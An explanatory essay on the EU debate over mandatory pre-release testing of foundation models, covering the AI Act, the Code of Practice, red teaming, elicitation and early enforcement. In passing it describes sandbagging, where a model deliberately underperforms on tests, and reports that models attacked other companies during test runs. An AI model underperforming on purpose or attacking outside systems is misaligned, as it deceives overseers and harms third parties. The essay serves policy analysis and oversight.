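# Compulsory testing of foundation models before release: red teaming, cybersecurity, interpretability and predictability

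## The proposal and its terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, is a familiar example. The companies that train these models sell access to them, and other firms use them to build products such as chatbots, search tools and programming assistants. In 2023, negotiators of the European Union's AI Act disagreed about which of these companies should have to test what. One proposal was to legally require developers to test the model itself before supplying it to anyone.

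The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, put this proposal bluntly in *Protect the EU AI Act* (November 2023). It argued that providers of foundation models should test for cybersecurity, interpretability and predictability, which "simply cannot be implemented at the system level alone". It called for mandatory testing of the model, both internally by the developer's own staff and externally by people outside the company, to establish whether the model is suitable for supply in the EU's single market.

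The Institute wrote this short campaigning text while France, Germany and Italy were trying to keep foundation models out of the law. It did not define any of the three properties or cite experiments to support the sentence. Evidence can still support or undermine the claim once its terms are defined.

### Models and systems

Suppose a developer sells the same language model to a bank and a software company. The bank uses it in a customer service chat, with instructions to discuss only accounts and cards, a filter that blocks other subjects, and access to the logged-in customer's balance. The software company uses it to build a coding agent, with access to a code repository, permission to run the programs it writes, and as many attempts as it needs.

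The model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers (the weights) that turns an input into an output. A system is a model together with the instructions, tools, filters, interface and monitoring used with it. The bank and the software company therefore run different systems on the same model.

System-level testing means testing the chatbot or agent as its users meet it. A bank's testers, for example, would try to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance and would check what it tells people about overdraft fees. They would have no reason to test whether the underlying model can find a vulnerability in a web server. If they tried, the chatbot's filter would probably block the request, and the result would reflect the filter rather than the model's ability.

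Model-level testing means testing the model apart from any one application, including versions without its safeguards. The developer's testers can ask the model the question about the web server, but they cannot know that a bank will one day connect the model to customers' balances, or how carefully the bank will do it.

### What a test involves

Safeguards are measures to prevent harmful use. Some are in the model, such as refusals the developer has trained into it, and others are in the system, such as the bank's filter. Testers can leave safeguards on to see whether they work, or remove them to see what harm the model could help cause if an attacker later got round them.

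Much testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) gives the example of HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on seven measures: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Every model performs the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. Kutterer also names cost and access to data as obstacles. Access is a particular problem with closed models, which outsiders can use only on the developer's terms.

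Red teaming is a less regular form of testing, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or system fail or do harm, and adapt their methods as they learn what works. The term comes from security practice. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes red teams as groups that pretend to be a threat actor so that an organisation can improve. The AI Act uses the term "adversarial testing". A red team can find failures that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. If it finds none, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the testers may have run out of time, skill or ideas.

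The same doubt applies to any test of a model's abilities. Testers address it through elicitation, which means trying to draw out the best performance a model can give. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a single attempt without help may pass it with better instructions, a set of tools and fifty tries. Testers supply these through a harness, the software that runs a model on a task and gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a poor harness, they will understate the model's abilities. They also cannot test only for what the developer built the model to do, because foundation models can show abilities beyond those their developers envisioned, as Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* points out.

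Elicitation also blurs the line between model and system. To test how well a model acts, testers must give it tools, and the resulting harness looks much like the software company's coding agent. The distinction still holds, because the harness is meant to show what the model can do and the agent to serve a customer. But a "model-level" result always depends partly on the harness.

### The three properties

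Interpretability here means how well people can explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), from the American standards agency NIST, reserves "explainability" for how easily people can understand a model's operations, and uses "interpretability" for whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. The choice of definition largely determines who can test for interpretability. Explaining behaviour from the inside requires access to the model's weights and internal activity, known as white-box access, which a bank that rents the model over the internet doesn't have. Under NIST's definition, the bank is better placed to do the testing, because it can observe whether its own staff make sense of the answers.

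Predictability is the degree to which people can forecast a model's abilities and its behaviour in use from what they know before release. The European Parliament linked it to interpretability in its 2023 amendments to the Act. It left narrower models out of its definition of foundation models because their greater interpretability makes their behaviour "less unpredictable". However, a model can be predictable without being interpretable. An engineer may forecast a model's error rate quite well from a thousand earlier trials without knowing how the model works inside.

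"Cybersecurity" is the most slippery of the three, because it covers several different things:

- Resistance to attack. Parliament's recital on the subject, written for high-risk AI systems, concerns attempts by outsiders to alter how a system behaves: by poisoning its training data, feeding the trained model hostile inputs, extracting confidential information, or breaking into the infrastructure underneath.
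- Protection of the model as an asset. A proposal by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Stanford CRFM (2023), would have had developers control physical and digital access to weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Bruegel adds the risk that someone simply bribes an insider.
- The model's usefulness to an attacker. The Future of Life Institute had this in mind when it listed instructions for making malware among the things that set foundation models apart from other products.

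These require different tests in different places. An auditor can inspect the locks on a data centre without querying the model. Finding out whether the model can write malware requires model-level testing with strong elicitation. Resistance to hostile inputs should be tested at both the model and system levels, because the bank's filter may block an attack that would work on the bare model, while the bank's access to live accounts gives attackers a route that the bare model does not.

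### From regulated uses to regulated models

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI applications into risk classes by intended use and did not require testing of foundation models as such. Bruegel traces this approach to product law, in which a product has a single, well-defined purpose. Kutterer explains that under the draft, model suppliers only had to cooperate with the firms building systems from their models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. It extended some duties to general-purpose AI but only for high-risk uses, so a developer could avoid these duties by ruling out such uses in its terms.

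Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The amendments included a new Article 28b, which set requirements that providers would have had to meet before putting a foundation model on the market, whether alone, inside a product or under an open-source licence. They would have had to design and develop the model for "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (people's ability to correct or stop it), safety and cybersecurity. They would also have had to assess those levels by appropriate methods "such as" model evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing.

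The Institute's three properties come from a longer list that Parliament had already adopted. Parliament's drafting was loose. It set no threshold for "appropriate", and the words "such as" make independent experts only an example of a good method, which falls short of the external testing the Institute wanted. Part of the reason, given in a recital in the explanatory preamble, is that expertise in checking foundation models against legal requirements was lacking and methods for third-party audits were still under development. Bruegel welcomed the new duties but thought they lacked detail and would depend heavily on standards that did not yet exist.

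Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, tried to reach a compromise between Parliament and the governments by proposing tiered rules. Google (2023), in an October paper that cautioned against a multi-tier framework, describes the plan as common requirements for all foundation models, plus specific requirements for "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Vetted external testers would have red-teamed the very capable models. An industry statement published by Hub France IA (2024) accepted that such models can carry greater risks but said the red-teaming process was not clear enough to follow.

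An agreement on tiers seemed close after a negotiating session on 24 October, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), and Spain presented a draft on 5 November. Two days later, Spain proposed a plan for enforcement. Akin reports that the Commission alone would have enforced the duties on foundation models and could have demanded access to a model, and that internal or qualified external red teams would have carried out adversarial evaluations of "high-impact" models. The Commission could also have delegated its audits to independent auditors or vetted red-team experts, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*. The Institute asked for both internal and external testing. By Akin's account, the Spanish plan required only one of them, so a company's own red team might have been enough unless the Commission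 chose to investigate.

The talks broke down on 10 November. Bareis (2023) attributes the deadlock to Germany, France and Italy refusing tighter rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that the code would have carried no sanctions at first. The Institute was arguing against this position.

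Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise on 1 December. Every commercial provider would publish basic facts about its model. Only providers of high-impact models would have to red-team them internally, report the results to a new AI Office, and open them to approved outside auditors. Whether a model counted as high-impact would depend on how widely people used it, which Stanford CRFM suggested measuring by the number of customers, applications or queries.

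The compromise that negotiators reached on 8 December used a different criterion. It presumed "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Kutterer lists the extra duties for those models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, take corrective measures, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The list does not include interpretability or predictability. Article 28b never became law because Parliament's position of 13 March 2024 replaced the June amendments (Council of the EU, 2024). The evaluation duty is now in Article 55 of the Act.

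### Enough, necessary, or meaningless

Much of the 2023 argument ran together three claims about testing, and each needs different evidence.

The sufficiency claim is that if a model passes its tests, others can safely build on it. One well-tested model that does harm because of the setting someone put it in is enough to refute this. Hardly anyone made the claim so bluntly. The Institute accepted that downstream firms would still have to deal with the risks of their own uses, and Parliament wrote that deployers are best placed to understand how a high-risk system will work in practice. But the Institute also wanted model tests to determine whether a model is suitable for the market, which makes it easy to treat a pass as a licence.

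The necessity claim is that system-level testing leaves a gap which only model-level testing can fill. The Institute's sentence implies this by using the word "alone". In the claim's strong form, tests of an application cannot reveal the problem at all, as with the bank that learns only about its own filter. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* has a somewhat different version, in which smaller firms inherit flaws built into the model and may be unable to fix them. Efficiency is another reason to test models. Parliament observed that developers can reuse one foundation model in countless systems, and finding a fault once at the source takes less work than finding it repeatedly downstream. That makes model testing sensible but not indispensable, and some of the Institute's own examples support only this much. For example, a more accurate model makes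 every product built on it more reliable, but the maker of a product can measure accuracy too.

The system-only claim is that tests are meaningful only when run on the finished application, because harm depends on use. The Institute was responding to a version of this claim that compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, which no designer can make safe against a user who wants to hurt someone. If the claim is right, a model's test results do not carry over to the systems built on it, and requiring model tests achieves little. The claim is wrong if those results help predict how the systems behave.

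The necessity claim and the system-only claim cannot both be true. Necessity and sufficiency are independent, so a test may be indispensable and still leave most of the danger unexamined.

Whether the law should compel any of this is a separate question. The Institute attacked an alternative that included model cards, short documents in which a developer describes its model's data, performance and limits. People who propose model cards also value facts about the model, but they disagreed with the Institute about who should check those facts and what should happen to a developer that gets them wrong.

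## What European law requires before a model is released

The final AI Act requires most developers to produce documents rather than run specific tests. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and the results, but the provider can choose the tests.

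Article 55 makes testing mandatory only for models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers that release such a model under an open licence still have these duties and the others that come with systemic risk.

Article 55 does not set a date for the evaluation. Recital 114, in the preamble, calls for evaluation in particular before a provider first places the model on the market. It also provides for internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". Courts and regulators use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack. A provider relying on the Act alone could therefore argue that testing by its own red team was enough.

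### What became of Article 28b

Besides the six properties, Parliament's Article 28b would have required providers of all foundation models to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document the risks they could not remove. Parliament also wanted them to register each model in an EU database. Article 55 sets a narrower test of whether the model creates systemic risk and whether the provider has dealt with it.

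Interpretability and predictability were dropped from Article 55, and they are also absent from Annex XI, which lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. For models with systemic risk, the annex requires providers to describe in detail their evaluation strategies and results, including how they identify the model's limitations, and any internal or external adversarial testing. Providers must also explain their main design choices. The regulator can learn from this how the developer made the model, but not whether anyone can explain the model's behaviour.

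The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the practical detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk and touches on all six properties.

| Property in Article 28b | Article 55 | Safety and Security chapter of the Code |
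|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Duty to protect the model and its infrastructure | Detailed protective measures; "cyber offence" is a risk every signatory must assess |
| Safety | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | The subject of the whole chapter |
| Corrigibility | Not named | Partly covered by "loss of control", another risk every signatory must assess |
| Interpretability | Not named | Lack of explainability is on a list of possible sources of risk |
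| Predictability | Not named | Signatories must make certain forecasts and look for unexpected behaviour |
| Performance | Not named | Unreliable performance is on a list of possible sources of risk |

The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 requires providers to protect the model itself from attackers. Under the Code, a provider must decide which attackers it will defend against, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The drafters had in mind a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on one operation. Protective measures include encrypting the model's weights, limiting access to the weights and having red teams attack the company's own defences. A provider is exempt from these requirements if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. Providers assess the model's usefulness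 to an attacker separately, when they evaluate systemic risks.

Interpretability appears in the Code mainly as a tool for testers, who should have access to a model's internal activity where appropriate. A provider also has to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about developments that affect its safeguards, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. But no provision requires a given level of interpretability before release.

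Article 28b required the model to be predictable. Under the Code, the provider must instead estimate when it will have a model in a higher class of risk, describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would fail, and allow a safety margin for errors in its assessment. A provider can do all of this even for a model whose behaviour it often fails to predict, as long as the margin is wide enough.

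### From framework to release

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce the risks from its models. The Code requires the provider to define risk tiers in advance and describe the safeguards it would need at each. The provider must also specify when during development it will run lighter tests, such as automated ones, and assign responsibility for decisions.

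The provider's management must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after the provider notifies the Commission that its model is in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before release. The provider must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation. After release, the provider must review the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that its staff are not following it.

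Next, the provider identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios describing how each risk might lead to harm.

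The provider then analyses each risk. It starts with information that does not depend on the model, such as research literature, past incidents and interviews with experts, and uses this to design its evaluations. It combines the results with the scenarios to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is allowed. Verbal ratings make sense where nobody has good data, though they are harder to prove wrong.

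The provider uses the estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. Its safety margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers get round. Within these limits, the provider sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. Neither Article 55 nor the Code contains a score above which a model may not go on sale.

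If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold the model back, restrict its release, or withdraw it if it is already on the market, as necessary. It must add safeguards, then identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable. It can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. For example, if it has added a filter against requests for help with hacking, it need not repeat a study of biological weapons that the filter does not affect.

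Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify the decision to release the model, give all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the provider to show only favourable examples.

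The Report is due by the time of release, but no official has to approve it first. A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may be allowed to deliver the full Report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for release. A company must therefore test the model and explain its decision before selling it, but the decision to release remains the company's.

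### What counts as an adequate test

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice, so copying a competitor's tests may not be enough. Providers can choose among benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and other methods, including human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour or capabilities.

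Appendix 3 sets three standards of rigour. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the setting of the test. A provider can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

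The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must try to avoid underestimating the model and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test. They can do this by adjusting the instructions, tools and computing time, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further for the task. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what the attackers in the provider's own scenarios could manage and how customers will probably use the model.

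Besides drawing out what the model can do, the provider must test any safeguard, such as a refusal or a filter, that the decision to release depends on. The tests must cover how well the safeguard holds when people attack it and how likely it is to weaken over time. The more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the testing has to be.

The Code is fairly concrete about the testers and what they need:

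- **Expertise.** Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field can serve as evidence.
- **Access.** Testers should be able to use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. As appropriate, they should also get white-box access to its internal activity and see its chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering.
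- **Information.** This can include the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Staff and computing power.** The budget must cover long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software faults or refusals that lower a score artificially.

Only a few of these requirements are numerical, and even the 20 days are an example. Most depend on what is "adequate" or "appropriate". A fixed list of tests would have gone out of date quickly, but this wording leaves room for a provider and the AI Office to disagree about whether three weeks of testing was enough, or whether an evaluator should have seen the model's internal activity.

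### When a provider must use outsiders

The Code goes further than recital 114 on outside testing by requiring signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. Evaluators count as independent if they do not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in their management, and the provider does not control their conclusions. They need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security, and they are entitled to the same kind of access, information and time as an internal team. The provider may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model or the resulting outputs without their express permission.

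There are two exceptions. Under one, a provider can do without outsiders if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must have no reason to expect a materially different or greater risk.

The reference can be any suitable model that was on the market before the Code was published, including one that no outside evaluator has tested. The exception is more useful for smaller and cheaper models than for a company's newest flagship, which will rarely score below a model from the first half of 2025. A flagship that has completed the full process can also become the reference for its weaker successors.

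The second exception applies when a provider looks for qualified outside evaluators but fails to appoint any. The provider must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It can still release the model without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when judging the risk and explain in its Model Report why it had no outside evaluators. The Code does not quantify this uncertainty.

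After release, the provider must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

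### Model rules that take account of systems

Recital (b) states that the chapter applies to providers of models and not to systems, but adds that a provider's assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the architecture of the system around the model, other software that may incorporate it, and the computing resources available when it runs. These can change the model's effects. A model with more computing time can make more attempts at a problem, and a surrounding program can weaken a safeguard that worked on the model alone.

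In the earlier example of the software company's coding agent, the model's supplier can easily foresee that customers will let the model edit a code repository and run programs, because this is a common use. Appendix 3 requires the supplier to test the model with tools and software that match those it plans or is considering for the model, and those it knows people use with similar models, unless it can exclude such a use. The supplier would therefore have to test the model in something like a coding agent.

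A provider can foresee that a bank will use its model in a customer service chatbot, but it may never learn that the bank has connected the chatbot to live accounts with careless permissions. The Code requires the provider to describe to the AI Office how its model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The provider must monitor the model within its own products, but the Code does not require it to inspect every customer's system.

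The Code therefore falls between the positions taken in 2023. It requires model-level testing, as the Institute wanted, but testers must also imitate the model's surroundings in advance, because these affect the danger, as the Institute's opponents argued. The provider must update its assessment if the model's use or its place in other systems later changes enough to undermine the case for release. Firms that modify someone else's model can take on duties of their own.

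### A calendar for one release

Suppose a company called Kestrel realises during training that its new model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission. Kestrel has never released a model of this class and plans to release this one 16 weeks after notification.

| Week | What Kestrel does | What determines the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notifies the Commission and opens a call for outside evaluators; automated tests are already running at set points in training | The Act for the notification; Kestrel for the rest |
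| 4 | Confirms its Framework and closes the call | Four-week limit for the Framework; 20 business days as the Code's example for the call |
| 5 | Has given the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Limit of five business days |
| 6 | Finishes training and its risk scenarios | Kestrel |
| 7–10 | Has its own staff and outsiders test the model, with tools and without trained refusals | Kestrel, using the Code's 20 business days |
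| 11 | Estimates the risks and finds the cyber risk unacceptable | Kestrel |
| 12–13 | Trains new refusals and adds a filter | Kestrel |
| 14–15 | Has testers attack the new safeguards, reassesses the cyber risk and accepts it | Must finish before release |
| 16 | Releases the model and delivers the Model Report | Report due by release |
| 42 | Delivers an updated Report | Six-month limit for a provider's most capable models |
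| 68 | Reviews its Framework | Twelve-month limit, counted from release |

Kestrel could not have fully tested its safeguards before week 14, because the final versions did not exist yet. A schedule that puts all the testing in one block, with release the following Monday, leaves no time to act on an unwelcome result.

Kestrel settles its tiers in week 4, before the main results start to arrive in week 7, which is the right order. But the deadlines don't guarantee this order. If the company had notified the Commission only six weeks before release, it could have confirmed its first Framework in week 4 with much of the testing already done, and so decided how much risk was acceptable after seeing the scores. The AI Office would see when the company confirmed the Framework, but would have to ask when the results came in.

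Kestrel can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. If it decides in week 30 to give the model new tools that materially undermine its earlier case for release, it must finish a new assessment and update the Report before offering the tools to customers.

### Signing, and what happens otherwise

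The Code is voluntary. According to Arab 48, the Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Article 55 applies equally to companies that have not signed, but they must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), describes the choice as signing or complying with the Code's chapters "another way". Signing the Code, or even following it, is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

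The number of companies that face the systemic-risk duties depends on the threshold. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it or add criteria based on capability. A procedure written for a few of the world's richest technology companies would burden a mid-sized firm much more, although small firms can submit less detailed reports and seek help from the AI Office.

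### The Commission's powers and their first use

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models that were on the market before the duties began have extra time to comply. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

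The AI Office can also test a model itself. Under *Article 92* of the Act, it may do so to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted procedural rules for this on 20 July 2026, including rules on access to models through programming interfaces.

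This power partly makes up for the lack of prior approval, because a provider that has tested badly cannot count on the AI Office accepting its report. But the Office needs people who can do the work. In 2025 the drafters of the safety chapter called for a safety unit of 100 staff and complained that nobody in the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Since then the Commission has set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also has channels for whistleblowers and firms that build on a model to report violations.

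The Commission's strongest measure is to take a model off the market. On 11 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

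The AI Office's first formal step was to send providers requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates the requests to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq describes one set of requests on safety and security, which covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Arab 48 instead links that figure to safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about their testing.

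The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other companies during test runs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that competition could lead companies to sell products they had not tested enough.

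Those attacks also show a limit of tying the main assessment to release, because the harm happened while the companies were still testing. Before release, the Code relies on lighter evaluations, measures to isolate models from other computers, and incident reports, which are due within five days of a provider learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A provider that met every deadline in Kestrel's calendar could still cause harm in week 8.

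The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. None of these accounts, the latest being Mätzler's of 2 December 2026, reports a fine, a recall or an AI Office evaluation of a provider's model. The requests do not imply that a company has broken the law.

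## Three views on who should test what

The AI Act and the Code of Practice settled for now who must test, but people still disagree about who should test what. Some want the law to compel tests of the model itself. Others would test finished systems and regulate how people use them. A third group accepts tests of the model but would let the developer choose the method. The groups overlap. Google, for example, argued for the second and third positions in the same paper.

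### Compelling tests of the model

The Future of Life Institute based its case on decisions that only a model's developer can make. It argued that if a developer trains a model on biased data, products that use the model will discriminate more, whatever their makers do. Suppose the bank in the earlier example uses its model to draft replies to customers who ask for an overdraft, and the drafts discourage people with foreign surnames. The bank can instruct the model to treat everyone alike and check a sample of the replies, but it can't retrain the model on better data. The Institute admitted that application developers can reduce factual mistakes. This is consistent with its argument, which requires only that they start from a worse position than necessary and that the model's developer could have prevented this.

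Many firms share one model, which makes it what the Institute called a "single failure point". Flaws in the model are certainly hard for downstream firms to trace, though the Institute's prediction that nobody would be able to trace or mitigate their effects if the job fell to those firms is too strong. Suppose the bank and a recruitment agency use the same model and each see a few similar odd replies. Neither knows about the other, so the bank suspects its own instructions and the agency suspects its own data.

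The 2023 essay *A law for foundation models*, on the OECD's AI site, adds that the company held responsible for a model's risks may lack the access needed to check them. In its example, a European firm builds recruitment software on GPT-4 and a city buys the software to process job applications. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, the software firm would have had to answer for risks that came from OpenAI's data and design choices, because the firm gave the model a purpose. It could not inspect the training data or find out what OpenAI had failed to evaluate, yet it risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI already knew about some of the risks, such as its training data favouring certain languages, since over 60% of websites are in English. The essay proposes making each company responsible for the model while that company controls it.

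Small firms had a financial interest in this. In December 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* for outside bodies to check very large models against the legal requirements (third-party conformity assessment). It wanted to spare start-ups and medium-sized developers. Its president, Oliver Grün, thought the law should essentially regulate applications, and models only if they dominate the market. The Future of Life Institute cited the Alliance as an ally, but their reasons would justify testing different models. A highly capable model with few customers would worry someone concerned about malware or pathogens much more than someone concerned about market power.

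Some people compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, and the Institute replied that gun rights advocates argue the same way. It accepted that people cause the harm, but said that restrictions on how companies develop and distribute a technology can still reduce the damage, even when the technology falls into the wrong hands. It also rejected the complaint that no other product faces rules at the model level, because OpenAI itself treats its models as products by charging for access to them.

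The Institute wanted these duties in law because a company can ignore a code of conduct, or follow only the parts it likes. Its example was X, formerly Twitter, which left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation when the Commission had no power to stop it. The Institute also did not expect customers to punish a careless developer, since a few companies dominate the market and customers may have no alternative.

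The Institute argued that model cards would add nothing. Google researchers had introduced them in 2019, and developers already used them widely. Model cards are also self-assessments, with no third party to confirm what the developer writes. The Institute preferred Parliament's technical documentation, which would have included foreseeable risks, benchmark performance and test results. But developers would have written that too, making it a longer self-assessment with the same weakness. The Institute's case therefore depends on its demand for outside tests.

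Some other supporters of binding rules asked for less. Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups endorsed Spain's proposal in November 2023 and urged lawmakers to resist lobbying by large technology companies, according to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023). The Open Markets Institute signed a letter that it presents, in *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, as a call for developer accountability at a time when the G7, Britain and the United States were relying on non-regulatory measures. The Spanish plan did not require outside testers, which the Institute insisted on. Researchers from the AI Now Institute and other organisations, backed by more than 50 signatories, focused on making the Act cover a wide range of general-purpose AI, not just chatbots. Euronews (2023)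 reported that Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, complained to the French, Italian and German leaders that their support for self-regulation was delaying the Act.

Once the duty was in law, people in this camp turned to its content and enforcement. In March 2025, representatives of the institutions that had negotiated the Act protested in a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that the draft Code made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said they had never intended this. Another open letter asks the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, whose director signed it along with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament.

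### Regulating uses

The governments of Italy, France and Germany, in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), wrote that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. They distinguished between models and the general-purpose systems that people can apply to specific tasks, and thought regulation suited the systems better. On this view, if the same language model is used to draft party invitations and to screen job applicants, the difference in risk comes from the use.

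The governments also had economic reasons, since they wanted European companies to compete and feared that untested norms would get in the way. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate applications "to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to the Reuters report *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), carried by Inquirer Technology. Franziska Brantner of the economics ministry stressed that nobody had yet defined the field technically or legally.

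The governments opposed a binding standard for the model and a separate tier for the strongest models, but they did not claim that testing a model is pointless. They would have made it mandatory to publish model cards. The cards were to draw on good industry practice, and the governments' examples included studies of bias and red teaming for security. The Future of Life Institute was therefore wrong to say that the governments would exempt foundation models from regulation entirely, although the only immediate obligation was to publish information, with no penalty for failing to do so.

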